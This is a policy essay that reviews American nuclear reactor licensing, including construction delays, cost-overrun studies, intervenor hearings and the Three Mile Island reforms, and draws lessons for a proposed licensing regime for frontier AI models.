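Longstreth and colleagues report that the average time to get a reactor construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. A staff shortage probably caused much of the increase, since each Atomic Energy Commission employee had about four times as much work by the end of the decade. Opponents were also contesting more applications. Soon afterward a court required an environmental analysis for every licensing decision, which added about two years to the cases then pending.

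The two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania are often cited as an example of how the time between construction permit and operating license grew. Unit 1 got its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating license in July 1976, six years later. Unit 2 got its permit in May 1974 and its license in August 1987, thirteen years later. These periods include construction as well as review, so they do not measure the NRC's speed. Unit 2 was also unfinished when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. After the accident, the NRC issued no operating licenses until February 1980 and kept adding requirements.

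Other plants took much less time to build during the same period. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was also under construction at the time of the accident, and its owner finished it in six years. The NRC regulated both plants, so its rules alone cannot explain why one took more than twice as long as the other.

### What made reactors expensive

Researchers have tried to separate regulation from other causes by comparing countries. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. The Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear group behind the study, calls the United States an outlier in its summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Costs rose much more gently in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell continuously. This suggests that rising costs are not inherent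 in the technology. But it does not isolate regulation as the cause, because South Korea also has one utility that designs, builds and owns all its reactors.

The study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant had been built in a single night. Interest can be a large part of the cost of delay. A company that has borrowed $10 billion at 6% for a nearly finished plant pays $600 million in interest for each year of delay. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) criticize the study for this omission in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They add that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility without an independent audit. The international comparison is therefore weaker than its size suggests.

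The same data contain better evidence on the cost of changing rules during construction. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that American reactors that were under construction at the time of Three Mile Island and opened later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Overnight cost excludes interest, so the increase reflects extra work as well as waiting. Still, the industry was already in trouble, and Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of American project cancellations came before the accident.

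In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant design into 61 accounts and tracked it from 1976 to 1987. Indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision, caused 72% of the cost increase. Some of this came from new regulations that led engineers to redo drawings and builders to redo finished work.

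The researchers then examined a longer period, 1976 to 2017, for the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor. They attribute about 30% of its cost increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction. They assigned the causes themselves, using engineering knowledge and published sources, and safety rules probably influenced some of the design changes they counted separately. The building's direct costs were only 3% to 4% of a plant's total cost. The 30% is a reasonable estimate for this one structure, but not for whole reactors.

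*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) starts from two 1987 cost models for reactors of the same size. A well-run project cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months, while a typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. The typical plant cost 74% more even though builders of both kinds faced the same regulator in the same years.

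Their model attributes 47.7% of the total overrun to rework and makes the regulator responsible for 36.1% of the rework:

0.477 × 0.361 ≈ 17%

The regulator's full share could be larger, because the regulator can also slow workers down and add to interest costs. But the 36.1% rests partly on the model's assumption that the regulator causes all the rework from incomplete designs. A company can also cause this rework by starting to build too early.

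Some of the added cost paid for safety improvements. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, acknowledges that some rules came from experience, such as a 1975 fire that burned through cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, but considers it unknown whether the stricter rules were worth their cost.

### The reactors at Vogtle

The Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors in Georgia are a more recent test. Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate* reports that the owners expected to finish in 2017 for about $14 billion, but they finished in 2024. The Associated Press calculated the cost at $31 billion (Fortune, 2023), or nearly $35 billion including what Toshiba, then Westinghouse's owner, paid to get out of a fixed-price guarantee.

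Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy lists the root causes that the Energy Department found, which include an incomplete design, poor scheduling and too few experienced workers, but not slow licensing. Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* reports that 40% to 80% of components failed their tests in some periods.

The licensing rules made some of these problems worse. Longstreth and colleagues count 180 design changes during construction, each of which had to go through the NRC's amendment process. *Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays*, an article from the American Nuclear Society, argues that the delay was predictable in December 2011, when the NRC approved a late revision of the design.

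China built the same type of reactor as Vogtle's under a different regulator. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that the first Chinese plants took almost as long as Vogtle. The next series has reached its construction milestones in 48% less time on average, although most of those reactors are unfinished. This suggests that inexperience with a new design delayed Vogtle more than American licensing did.

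### Approval for new designs

NuScale, which designs small reactors, has a stronger complaint about delay. It applied for certification of its design at the end of 2016, submitting about 12,000 pages. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application. NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, but the certification did not take effect until February 2023. By then NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed its own approval.

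In November 2023 NuScale and its first customer, a group of utilities in the western United States, canceled their project. Its estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, which the companies attributed largely to higher material prices and interest rates. The NRC had taken six years to approve the reactor's design, but NuScale still could not sell it at a price its customer would pay. The NRC has also certified several large designs that no American utility has built, so licensing is not the only barrier to new reactors.

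Some evidence suggests that the rules favor established companies. The National Academies found that operators of existing reactors value stable requirements and are wary of sweeping changes, while developers of new designs want to depart from those requirements. Small developers may also be unable to survive an unexpected cost years before their first sale. But a license does not guarantee success. Westinghouse had an approved design and decades of experience when it went bankrupt in 2017.

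### Deadlines and fee caps

Congress tried to speed up licensing with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which authorized grants toward the licensing costs of advanced reactors, made it easier for the NRC to hire, and lowered some fees. The act set a 25-month limit for decisions on certain applications to build an already certified design next to an existing reactor. It also required the NRC to revise its mission to include avoiding unnecessary limits on the use of nuclear energy.

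President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, went further. It requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on an existing reactor's continued operation within a year, and to enforce these deadlines with caps on its fees. The order also gave the NRC 18 months to revise all its regulations. That period ended in November 2026, but the agency does not plan to finish its new rules for very small reactors until January.

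Early results are good. The NRC finished its technical review for TerraPower's construction permit early, in 18 months, and spent 11% less than it had budgeted. It also finished its reviews of a Kairos test reactor and NuScale's more powerful design early. An engineer at the utility Southern Company reports that a new process for approving output increases at existing reactors has cut review schedules by 40% and the work involved by 45%.

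The NRC was already getting faster before the 2025 order, so the order does not explain all of the speedup. TerraPower applied in March 2024, before Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, and the NRC approved NuScale's new design within a week of the order. The 18-month TerraPower review was still longer than the 1966 average, though reviewers in 1966 had fewer rules to apply.

Deadlines can also make reported review times misleading. Longstreth and colleagues warn that understaffed agencies may meet a deadline by delaying the official start of a review. An AI regulator should therefore publish the time from a developer's first submission to the final decision, and separately record how long it waited for the developer's answers.

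### The price of research on select agents

The pathogen rules offer a different test because they affect research rather than construction. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues studied scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the 2002 Bioterrorism Act. They found that each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding after the law, and that scientists left the field at a higher rate. The rate did not rise among researchers studying *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unlisted bacterium used for comparison.

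The study cannot show how much of the cost increase came from the registration rules, because the government was also spending heavily on biodefense at the time. In an invented example, annual grants rise from $10 million to $50 million and the number of papers doubles from 100 to 200, so output falls from 10 papers per million dollars to 4. If half of the $50 million went to building a secure laboratory, output per million dollars of other spending would be 8. Vaccine development can also use a lot of money without producing many papers, and new grants may take years to produce any.

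Its other results are more favorable to licensing. The number of papers, authors and participating institutions grew after 2002. Research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to. Generous public funding may have hidden such an effect, and an AI license would not come with similar grants for newcomers unless Congress provided them.

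### The charge that AI companies wanted a moat

When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out. In October of that year, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, said some large companies were stoking fears of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Altman had told the senators that he did not want to slow down small companies or open-source projects.

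A company's motives do not determine whether its proposal is good. OpenAI's later conduct is also mixed evidence for the charge. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on large developers without requiring a license. It may have preferred federal rules, which it could hope to influence.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, counts licensing among "nonproliferation" policies, which try to keep powerful AI in few hands. They think such policies would be hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. They also argue that the policies would reduce competition, so more products would depend on the same few models and a single flaw could affect them all. If a model leaked anyway, society would be vulnerable because it had neglected its other defenses. Narayanan and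 Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, for example by making computer systems harder to attack.

This is a good argument against a license that deliberately limits the number of developers. It is weaker against one that any safe applicant can get, especially if most developers are exempt. The disagreement also depends on how much damage one model could do. Companies can patch their software after a new kind of cyberattack, but a government cannot repair the harm from an engineered epidemic in the same way. A government can also pursue both licensing and resilience, although they would compete for money and attention.

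The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) argues almost the opposite, that a single federal regulator with clear rules helped American companies commercialize nuclear technology and could do the same for AI. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 introduced licenses while opening a field that the government had kept to itself. Private companies already dominate AI, so a license would add a restriction without giving them any new access.

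### Whether a license would keep newcomers out

Supporters of licensing reply that few companies can compete at the frontier anyway. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. If a license cost a developer $30 million a year in staff, tests and fees, that would equal 3% of AI research spending at a company that spends $1 billion a year on it, and 30% at one that spends $100 million. This could drive the smaller company out of the market. A spending threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would exempt it.

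This reply is convincing today but may become less so as training costs fall. If better methods cut those costs by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $3.7 million in three years. The $30 million license would then cost about eight times as much as the training. Legislators could exempt such models, but some of the exempted models might still be dangerous.

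A threshold can also discourage growth. A start-up that spends $990 million might avoid spending more, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a license. Congress could reduce this effect by phasing in duties as a developer grows, which the FRONTIER Act would do.

A licensing delay would take up a larger share of an AI model's useful life than of a nuclear reactor's. Spangler and colleagues expect the Vogtle reactors to run for 80 years, so even a 37-month wait is less than 4% of a plant's working life. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a three-month review would take up half of the model's time as the developer's best, and an 18-month review would make the model obsolete before its release.

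An AI developer can keep selling its previous model while a new one is under review, whereas a utility can't sell power from a new reactor until the reactor is licensed. If every frontier developer waits three months, their ranking would stay much the same. The delay would protect incumbents mainly if their models got through review faster, or if they could make small updates to an approved model while a newcomer waited for its first license. The delay would also help unlicensed foreign competitors. A regulator could shorten the wait by examining models during training, but it would need enough staff to keep up with every developer.

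Congress would need to collect evidence before the law took effect to determine later whether it had shielded incumbents from competition. There are already few frontier developers, so a small number of licensees would be weak evidence. A cluster of companies just below the licensing threshold would be better evidence, as would a series of start-ups selling themselves as they approached it. The regulator should also compare review times for newcomers and incumbents with similar models. First applications will take longer, so the fairest comparison is between a newcomer's second application and an incumbent's. If newcomers still waited much longer, or if licensed companies raised their prices while new competitors stopped applying, critics would have a strong case that licensing protects incumbents.

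## Public hearings and intervenors

How long a license takes also depends on who objects to it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a reactor may affect has the right to request a hearing on its application. If they qualify, the NRC must admit them as parties, known as intervenors.

### How to contest a reactor

Suppose a company applies to build a reactor beside a river, and a hydrologist living 20 miles downstream thinks the company has underestimated the floods. She learns of her right to a hearing from a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under the older rules she would usually have had 60 days to respond, so she would have to read 200 pages a day if the application were as long as NuScale's, which ran to 12,000 pages.

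Someone who wants to intervene must first show standing, meaning that the reactor could harm them and that the hearing could prevent the harm. For a new power reactor, the NRC normally presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles has standing. A campaign group can establish standing through a member who lives in that area.

She also needs at least one admissible contention, a specific claim that the application fails to meet a legal requirement. A general claim that the reactor is dangerous would fail. With evidence attached, she might succeed in claiming that the company used rainfall records ending in 1990 and that later storms would raise the water two meters higher. But she generally could not argue that the NRC's flood rules are too weak, because a hearing on one plant does not reopen rules that apply to all plants.

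A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two scientists or engineers, decides whether to admit the contention. If it does, the parties exchange documents and submit testimony, and the board rules on the dispute. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court.

The NRC tightened its test for admitting contentions in 1989. Until then, a challenger could get a contention admitted with a reasonably specific argument and look for evidence afterwards. Now the challenger must supply supporting facts or expert opinion at the start and show a genuine dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued over the change and lost in 1990. The stricter test keeps out speculation, but it favors groups that can pay an expert before they have seen any of the company's internal documents.

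The Supreme Court's 6–3 decision in *NRC v. Texas* on 18 June 2025 made admission even more important. Texas and others had sued over a license for a private nuclear waste storage facility. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue*, the court held that only parties admitted to the NRC's proceeding can challenge the resulting license in court, so submitting comments is not enough. Anyone the NRC refuses to admit can still appeal that refusal, but one of the challengers had already done so and lost. The court did not decide whether the NRC had the power to license the facility.

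### The hearing held when nobody objects

Congress added a second kind of hearing in 1957, after the Fermi 1 dispute. The NRC must hold it for every reactor construction permit, early site permit and combined license, even if there are no objections. The NRC changed this mandatory hearing radically in June 2026:

| | Contested hearing | Mandatory hearing before June 2026 | Mandatory hearing now |
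|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Licensing board | Usually the commissioners | NRC staff |
| When | Once the board admits a contention | After the staff's review | About 30 days after the NRC accepts the application |
| Can the public speak? | Only admitted parties take part fully | No | Yes |
| Result | Binding decision, open to appeal | Decision on whether the staff's review was adequate | Record of the public's comments |

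The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) argues that the old mandatory hearing repeated the staff's work and gave local people no chance to speak. It also argues that Congress wanted the hearing because the Atomic Energy Commission had conflicting roles, which were separated when the agency was split in 1974. Longstreth and colleagues would go further and abolish mandatory hearings.

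TMIA's *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* objects that people must now comment before the safety review exists, at a hearing that produces no findings. Early comments can tell reviewers what to look for, but they cannot identify errors in a review that has not yet been done. The agency also cites the reactor safety committee's advice as a reason not to check the staff's work again, although the NRC's November rule would narrow that committee's reviews.

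### Faster contested hearings

The NRC has kept contested hearings but tightened their schedule. In November 2025 it rescinded some of its hearing rules with immediate effect, calling them inconsistent with statutes or duplicative, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). A broader rule applies to cases announced from 3 December 2026. Campbell reports that the NRC expects most hearings to take 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest to take less than six. Earlier hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

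Starting hearings earlier accounts for most of the time saved. Boards used to wait for the staff to finish its review, but they will now begin as soon as practicable after admitting a contention. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said the hearing will never be the bottleneck in licensing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

The tests for standing and contentions stay much the same, but a challenger must now name the legal requirement at issue and specify whether the application omits something or gets something wrong. The NRC dropped plans to bar non-lawyers from representing groups and to make challengers argue their whole case before the board had admitted it.

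The hydrologist may face her greatest difficulty later, if the staff's review reveals a new problem after a date set in the hearing notice. To raise it, she must meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record, which normally requires showing that the issue is significant and would probably change the result.

### Calvert Cliffs and Shoreham

Longstreth and colleagues count one contested hearing with a "major intervention" in 1966 and nine in 1970, and attribute the increase to growing public fear of nuclear accidents. Companies were also filing many more applications, so the share that opponents contested probably rose less than ninefold.

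Opponents then won a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The Atomic Energy Commission's rules had let licensing boards ignore environmental issues that no party raised. A federal appeals court ruled that the boards had to consider them in the same way as safety issues. The ruling added about two years to pending cases. Longstreth and colleagues date it to 1972, but the court issued it in July 1971. The commission changed its hearing rules to comply a year later, which may explain their date.

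In *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), the NRC reasons that the ruling required only equal treatment of environmental and safety findings. Because its rules no longer require specific safety findings at a mandatory hearing, the agency removed the requirement for environmental findings too.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, is the best-known example of opponents stopping a finished reactor. By the time the utility completed it in the mid-1980s, the NRC required a workable emergency plan for the surrounding area. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate people safely, partly because many would have to drive toward the plant to get off the island. The county and the state refused to take part in emergency planning and contested the utility's own plan at hearings.

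The NRC changed its rules so that it could license a plant without local cooperation, and granted Shoreham a full-power license in April 1989. But the utility had already agreed to sell the plant to the state for $1 so that it could be closed. The reactor had cost about $5.5 billion and had run only in low-power tests. The hearings contributed to the delay, but the local governments' refusal to cooperate mattered more than any board's final ruling.

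### Whether hearings improve safety

No current public count appears to exist of how often boards admit contentions or how often an admitted contention changes a license. Individual cases suggest that most contentions fail but a few have large effects. In 2008, the board reviewing the owner's application to renew the licenses of the Indian Point plant near New York City admitted 15 of more than 100 contentions. The owner agreed in 2017 to close the plant, and the state and an environmental group dropped their challenges. The owner also blamed low electricity prices, so the hearing was probably only one of the causes.

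The strongest evidence that intervenors can find safety problems comes from the Byron plant in Illinois. Local groups, including a branch of the League of Women Voters, challenged the quality of the construction work. In January 1984 the licensing board refused an operating license, the first time a board had done so. The company got its license after extensive reinspection satisfied the board that its contractors had done the work properly.

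Intervenors also helped strengthen a rule for all reactors. During the emergency cooling hearings that began in 1972, the Union of Concerned Scientists and its allies questioned the government's experts for months. The Atomic Energy Commission then lowered the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to the present 2,200°F.

Critics reply that such results are rare. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) describes the process as formalistic, lengthy and costly, and says that parties have fought at length over issues with little effect on safety. Some opponents want to stop a plant regardless of the evidence, and delay helps them even if they lose.

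The direct cost of hearings is modest, but delay can be expensive. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the March version of the new rule, estimated that its changes would save all parties $51.7 million over five years. A company paying 6% interest on $10 billion of debt would pay $50 million in interest during a one-month delay. Running the hearing alongside the staff's review is therefore a sensible reform, provided that intervenors can still challenge the review's findings.

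Hearings also give people who must live with a risk a chance to question those who create it, which may make even the losing side more willing to accept the decision. But this benefit is limited if most residents never get a contention admitted.

### Boston's pathogen laboratory

Neighbors of a pathogen laboratory have no comparable right, because the select-agent program registers laboratories without a public hearing. The 2002 Bioterrorism Act also generally forbids the agencies that run the program to release records showing who is registered, where they are or which agents they hold. A public list of laboratories with anthrax would help thieves, but the secrecy also prevents neighbors from checking whether the regulator is doing its job.

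Opponents of Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories had to use environmental law instead. In 2003 the National Institutes of Health agreed to help pay for the building, which would include a biosafety level 4 laboratory in a densely populated part of the city. The federal money triggered a federal environmental review, and Massachusetts law required another.

Residents sued, arguing that the reviews had not properly considered a contagious outbreak or a less crowded site. Massachusetts's highest court agreed in 2007 that the state review was inadequate. That year, a National Research Council committee found that a new NIH risk assessment was not "sound and credible". NIH started again and in 2012 published a much fuller study, which covered 13 pathogens and compared the Boston site with a suburban and a rural one. It found the risk to the public very low at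 all three.

The courts accepted the new study. The university had finished the building in 2008, but level 4 research did not begin until 2018, after the city's health commission also approved it. The opponents got a better risk assessment and about a decade's delay, but not a different site. Their approach would be harder to repeat now, because the Supreme Court told judges in May 2025 to defer more to agencies on federal environmental reviews. It might not work against a privately funded laboratory in a state that does not require similar reviews.

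### Who could contest an AI license

The NRC's 50-mile presumption has no sensible equivalent for AI. A model running in Texas could help someone in London start an epidemic anywhere. People living near the data center could complain about its noise or water use, but the model would endanger them no more than anyone else.

If Congress let everyone object, the regulator might receive thousands of petitions about each developer. Congress could instead require the regulator to admit anyone who presented a specific safety claim with expert support, and guarantee a place to state attorneys general. Under *NRC v. Texas*, a group must be admitted to the hearing before it can challenge the decision in court. But agencies can admit parties who would lack standing in court, so a group might take part in the hearing and still be unable to appeal.

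Competitors would need a separate rule. A rival developer could show a clear financial interest and would have the experts to draft a contention, but it might mainly want to delay a better product. The NRC does not accept a competitor's lost business as grounds for standing, and an AI regulator should do the same. The rival could still send the regulator's staff evidence of a real danger.

### What evidence could be public

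The NRC posts much of each reactor application on its website, with trade secrets and security details removed. An AI developer could similarly publish the main claims in its safety case, the kinds of tests it ran, the pass marks and the number of failures. It would withhold its training methods, the prompts that defeated its safeguards and any dangerous answers the model gave.

Outsiders could check some of a developer's testing using only the public part of the evidence. For example, a statistician could see from a summary that many of the trials were reworded versions of the same scenarios, but could not judge whether questions about biological weapons were too easy without reading them. Attackers might use even a failure count to choose which model to try first. The regulator should decide what stays secret, because a developer could label an embarrassing result a trade secret.

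### Hearings and release cycles

If a developer released a new model every six weeks, an 11-month hearing would span about eight releases. Even a six-month hearing would finish long after the model had been replaced, so a hearing on every model would either stop development or come too late.

An AI regulator could hold a hearing on a developer's general license every few years, and another when a model exceeded limits set in that license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can let some license amendments take effect before a hearing ends if it finds that they involve no significant hazard. An AI regulator could do the same for a model that customers use through the developer's servers, because it could later order the developer to withdraw the model. It should finish any hearing before a developer publishes a model's weights, since nobody could recall them.

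### Substitutes for a hearing on each model

Hearings on general standards would fit AI best. The emergency cooling hearings covered every reactor at once, and an AI regulator could take evidence on how many tests a developer must run or how securely it must store weights. Most of that evidence could be heard in public. However, the standards would need frequent revision, and a hearing on them would not reveal that one company had ignored them, whereas a hearing on a single plant, like the one on Byron, might.

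A public advocate could look for such failures. Many states already have an office that represents consumers when utilities ask to raise prices. An AI advocate would need access to developers' files, its own technical experts and the right to appeal. At the NRC's cost of about $500,000 per employee, an office of ten would cost $5 million a year, or 2.5% of the $200 million budget in the earlier example. Congress has long barred the NRC from paying intervenors' expenses, so it might resist funding a permanent opponent. The advocate could also become too close to the developers or the regulator. It could not represent everyone, since some people want faster access to AI and others want to ban it.

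Cleared intervenors could examine evidence too dangerous to publish. The NRC already lets some parties see protected security information after a background check, if they need it for their case. Since 2015, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, has kept a panel of outside experts it can appoint to argue new legal questions. An AI regulator could keep a similar panel of biologists, security researchers and statisticians, cleared in advance so that background checks did not take time from the hearing. The regulator would have to exclude anyone who worked for the developer or hoped to. The panel could not tell the public everything it had seen, but the law should let it publish its conclusion and say whether the regulator had followed its advice.

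## Three Mile Island and the rewriting of a licensing regime

In February 1978, after the usual reviews and hearings, the NRC licensed the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Thirteen months later, about half its core melted. *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the accident, calls it the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear power regulation. Because the reactor had passed the NRC's review, investigators had to ask what the review had not covered.

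### The accident

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off the rising pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

The operators thought the valve had closed because its indicator light showed the signal sent to the valve, not whether the valve had moved. They also had no instrument to show whether water covered the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that they instead took a high water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, to mean that the core was covered. The level was high because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency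 cooling water that the core needed.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the radioactive releases as small, with no detectable health effects. About 2,000 people sued the plant's former owners, but a federal appeals court dismissed the last of their cases in December 2003. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the court found no evidence that the plaintiffs had received a dose large enough to harm them. The cleanup took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

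Before the accident, NRC staff focused on the sudden break of a large pipe when deciding which equipment mattered for safety. They did not include the relief valve, so it got less scrutiny. The NRC also took care to regulate "power plants not people", as Longstreth and colleagues put it, and largely left owners to run their plants. Yet the 1975 probabilistic risk assessment of American reactors had correctly identified the type of risk that led to the accident.

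### The warning from Ohio

A relief valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling water because the pressurizer level was rising. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes someone realized what was wrong and closed a backup valve.

Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. Two of its engineers urged the company to warn its customers not to cut off the emergency water too soon, but their memos stalled and no warning reached Three Mile Island. The NRC also knew about the event and did not alert other plants. One of its inspectors kept raising the matter and finally discussed it with two commissioners the week before the accident.

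Relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox reactors nine times before Three Mile Island. If each failure had a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a melted core (an invented figure), the chance of getting through all nine safely was:

0.9^9 ≈ 39%

Nine harmless failures were weak evidence that the next one would be harmless and much better evidence that the valve was unreliable. But someone had to collect and compare the reports to see the pattern.

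### The Kemeny Commission

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a 12-member commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* describes the members as coming from all walks of life. They included the governor of Arizona, a union president, a sociologist, a nuclear engineer and a woman who lived near the plant. Congress gave the commission the power to compel testimony, and its staff took more than 150 depositions.

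The commission reported in October 1979 and mainly blamed "people-related problems", meaning problems with the companies and the regulator as well as the operators. It found that the NRC had put licensing ahead of safety, and that the promotional attitude of the old Atomic Energy Commission persisted in some of the NRC's senior offices. A separate inquiry for the NRC, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reached many of the same conclusions, according to the Canadian Nuclear Association's *The TMI 2 Accident* (2014).

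The commission's members did not agree on everything. The record of a joint congressional hearing contains a supplemental statement by six of them and separate statements by Kemeny and by Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona. The commission did not ask for a general halt to new plants, which relieved the industry.

Ten years later the agency went through the recommendations one by one in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989). The table covers the main ones:

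| Recommendation | Outcome by 1989 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the five commissioners with a single administrator | Refused | A 1980 reorganization gave the chair more power instead |
| Set up an outside committee to watch the NRC and the industry | Adopted, then dropped | Carter created it in March 1980; the government abolished it after its July 1981 report |
| Let the reactor safety committee take part in license hearings as a party | Refused | The committee did not want the role; it gained the right to a written reply within 90 days when it proposes a rule |
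| Have the agency accredit training institutions for operators | Changed | An industry body accredits each plant's training; the NRC examines the operators |
| Study operating experience systematically | Adopted | The NRC opened an office for this in 1979 |
| Approve state and local emergency plans before licensing a plant | Adopted, then changed | The NRC later accepted a utility's own plan where local governments refused to cooperate |
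| Put new plants far from large populations | Not adopted | The NRC suspended work on a new siting rule and kept its existing policy |
| Impose substantial penalties for failing to report safety information | Adopted | The maximum fine rose from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation per day |
| Set criteria for revoking licenses and closing plants immediately | Changed | The NRC wrote a general enforcement policy and thought further criteria unnecessary |
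| Create an office to argue for safety at license hearings | Refused | The NRC thought its process was already open enough |

The NRC was assessing its own actions in this review, and it tends to present whatever it did as a response to the recommendation. Even so, the review shows that the agency accepted most of the new duties for utilities but resisted several changes that would have given outsiders more power over its decisions.

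The dispute over the single administrator was about accountability. Kemeny's commission thought five commissioners could not manage the agency effectively, and wanted one person whom the president could remove at any time. Four of the five commissioners then in office opposed the idea. The Senate passed a bill to adopt it in 1988, but the House did not act. A single administrator might have made faster decisions in an emergency, but would have been easier for a president to pressure. The dismissal of Commissioner Hanson in 2025 makes that risk look more important than it did in 1979.

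### New duties for the plants and the NRC

The NRC used its pause in licensing, which lasted until February 1980, to work out new requirements. It made operators study how heat and water behave in a damaged reactor, raised the passing score on their exams and required them to practice on simulators. Utilities redesigned control rooms and added displays of the most important safety readings. State and local authorities now had to rehearse emergency plans with the plants every two years.

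The new office for operating data was the most direct response to the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse. It worked separately from the staff who licensed and inspected plants. By 1989 it had produced 35 case studies and 180 engineering evaluations, on subjects such as faulty valves, and sent them to plants across the industry. The NRC also rewrote its reporting rules to get fuller accounts of important events and stop collecting reports of trivial ones.

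The resident inspector program was already running when the accident happened, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates its start to shortly afterwards. After 1979, the agency expanded the program and began placing two inspectors at every plant.

The NRC also became much more willing to impose fines. Longstreth and colleagues report that it issued eight times as many in 1987 as in 1978. The agency's own figures for reactors show a larger increase, from four fines totaling $58,000 in 1977 to 52 totaling $3,585,500 in 1987. The total rose about 62-fold while the number of fines rose 13-fold, partly because Congress had raised the maximum fine. The increase did not last, and reactor companies now rarely pay fines.

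A less famous reform concerned insurance. The owner of Three Mile Island had only $300 million of property insurance available for the cleanup, which cost more than three times as much. In 1987 the NRC required owners to carry $1.06 billion of coverage at each site and to give decontamination priority when spending it.

### An industry that inspected itself

The Kemeny Commission warned that obeying regulations would not guarantee safety, and wanted the industry to set and police its own higher standards. Utilities had already begun to organize, and within nine months of the accident they had formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company that ran an American power reactor joined.

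About every two years, the Institute sends each plant a review team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work and compares the plant with the best in the industry, whereas an NRC inspector checks whether it meets the rules. The Institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it has shown them to chief executives at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. The insurer that the utilities jointly own required membership in the Institute and considered the ratings when setting premiums, so a poor rating could also cost a company money.

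The companies had good reason to submit to this. A second accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country or led the NRC to close them. Federal law also made all reactor owners contribute if the damage from one accident exceeded that plant's liability insurance. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, titled his 1994 book on the Institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Most utilities also had a regional monopoly at the time, so a company could teach another how to run its plant without losing customers.

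Peach Bottom, the Pennsylvania plant where operators slept in the control room, was the Institute's hardest case. Peer pressure worked much better there after the NRC shut the reactors in 1987. The Institute's reviewers had criticized the plant for years without getting its managers to change. After the shutdown, the Institute told the owner's board that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

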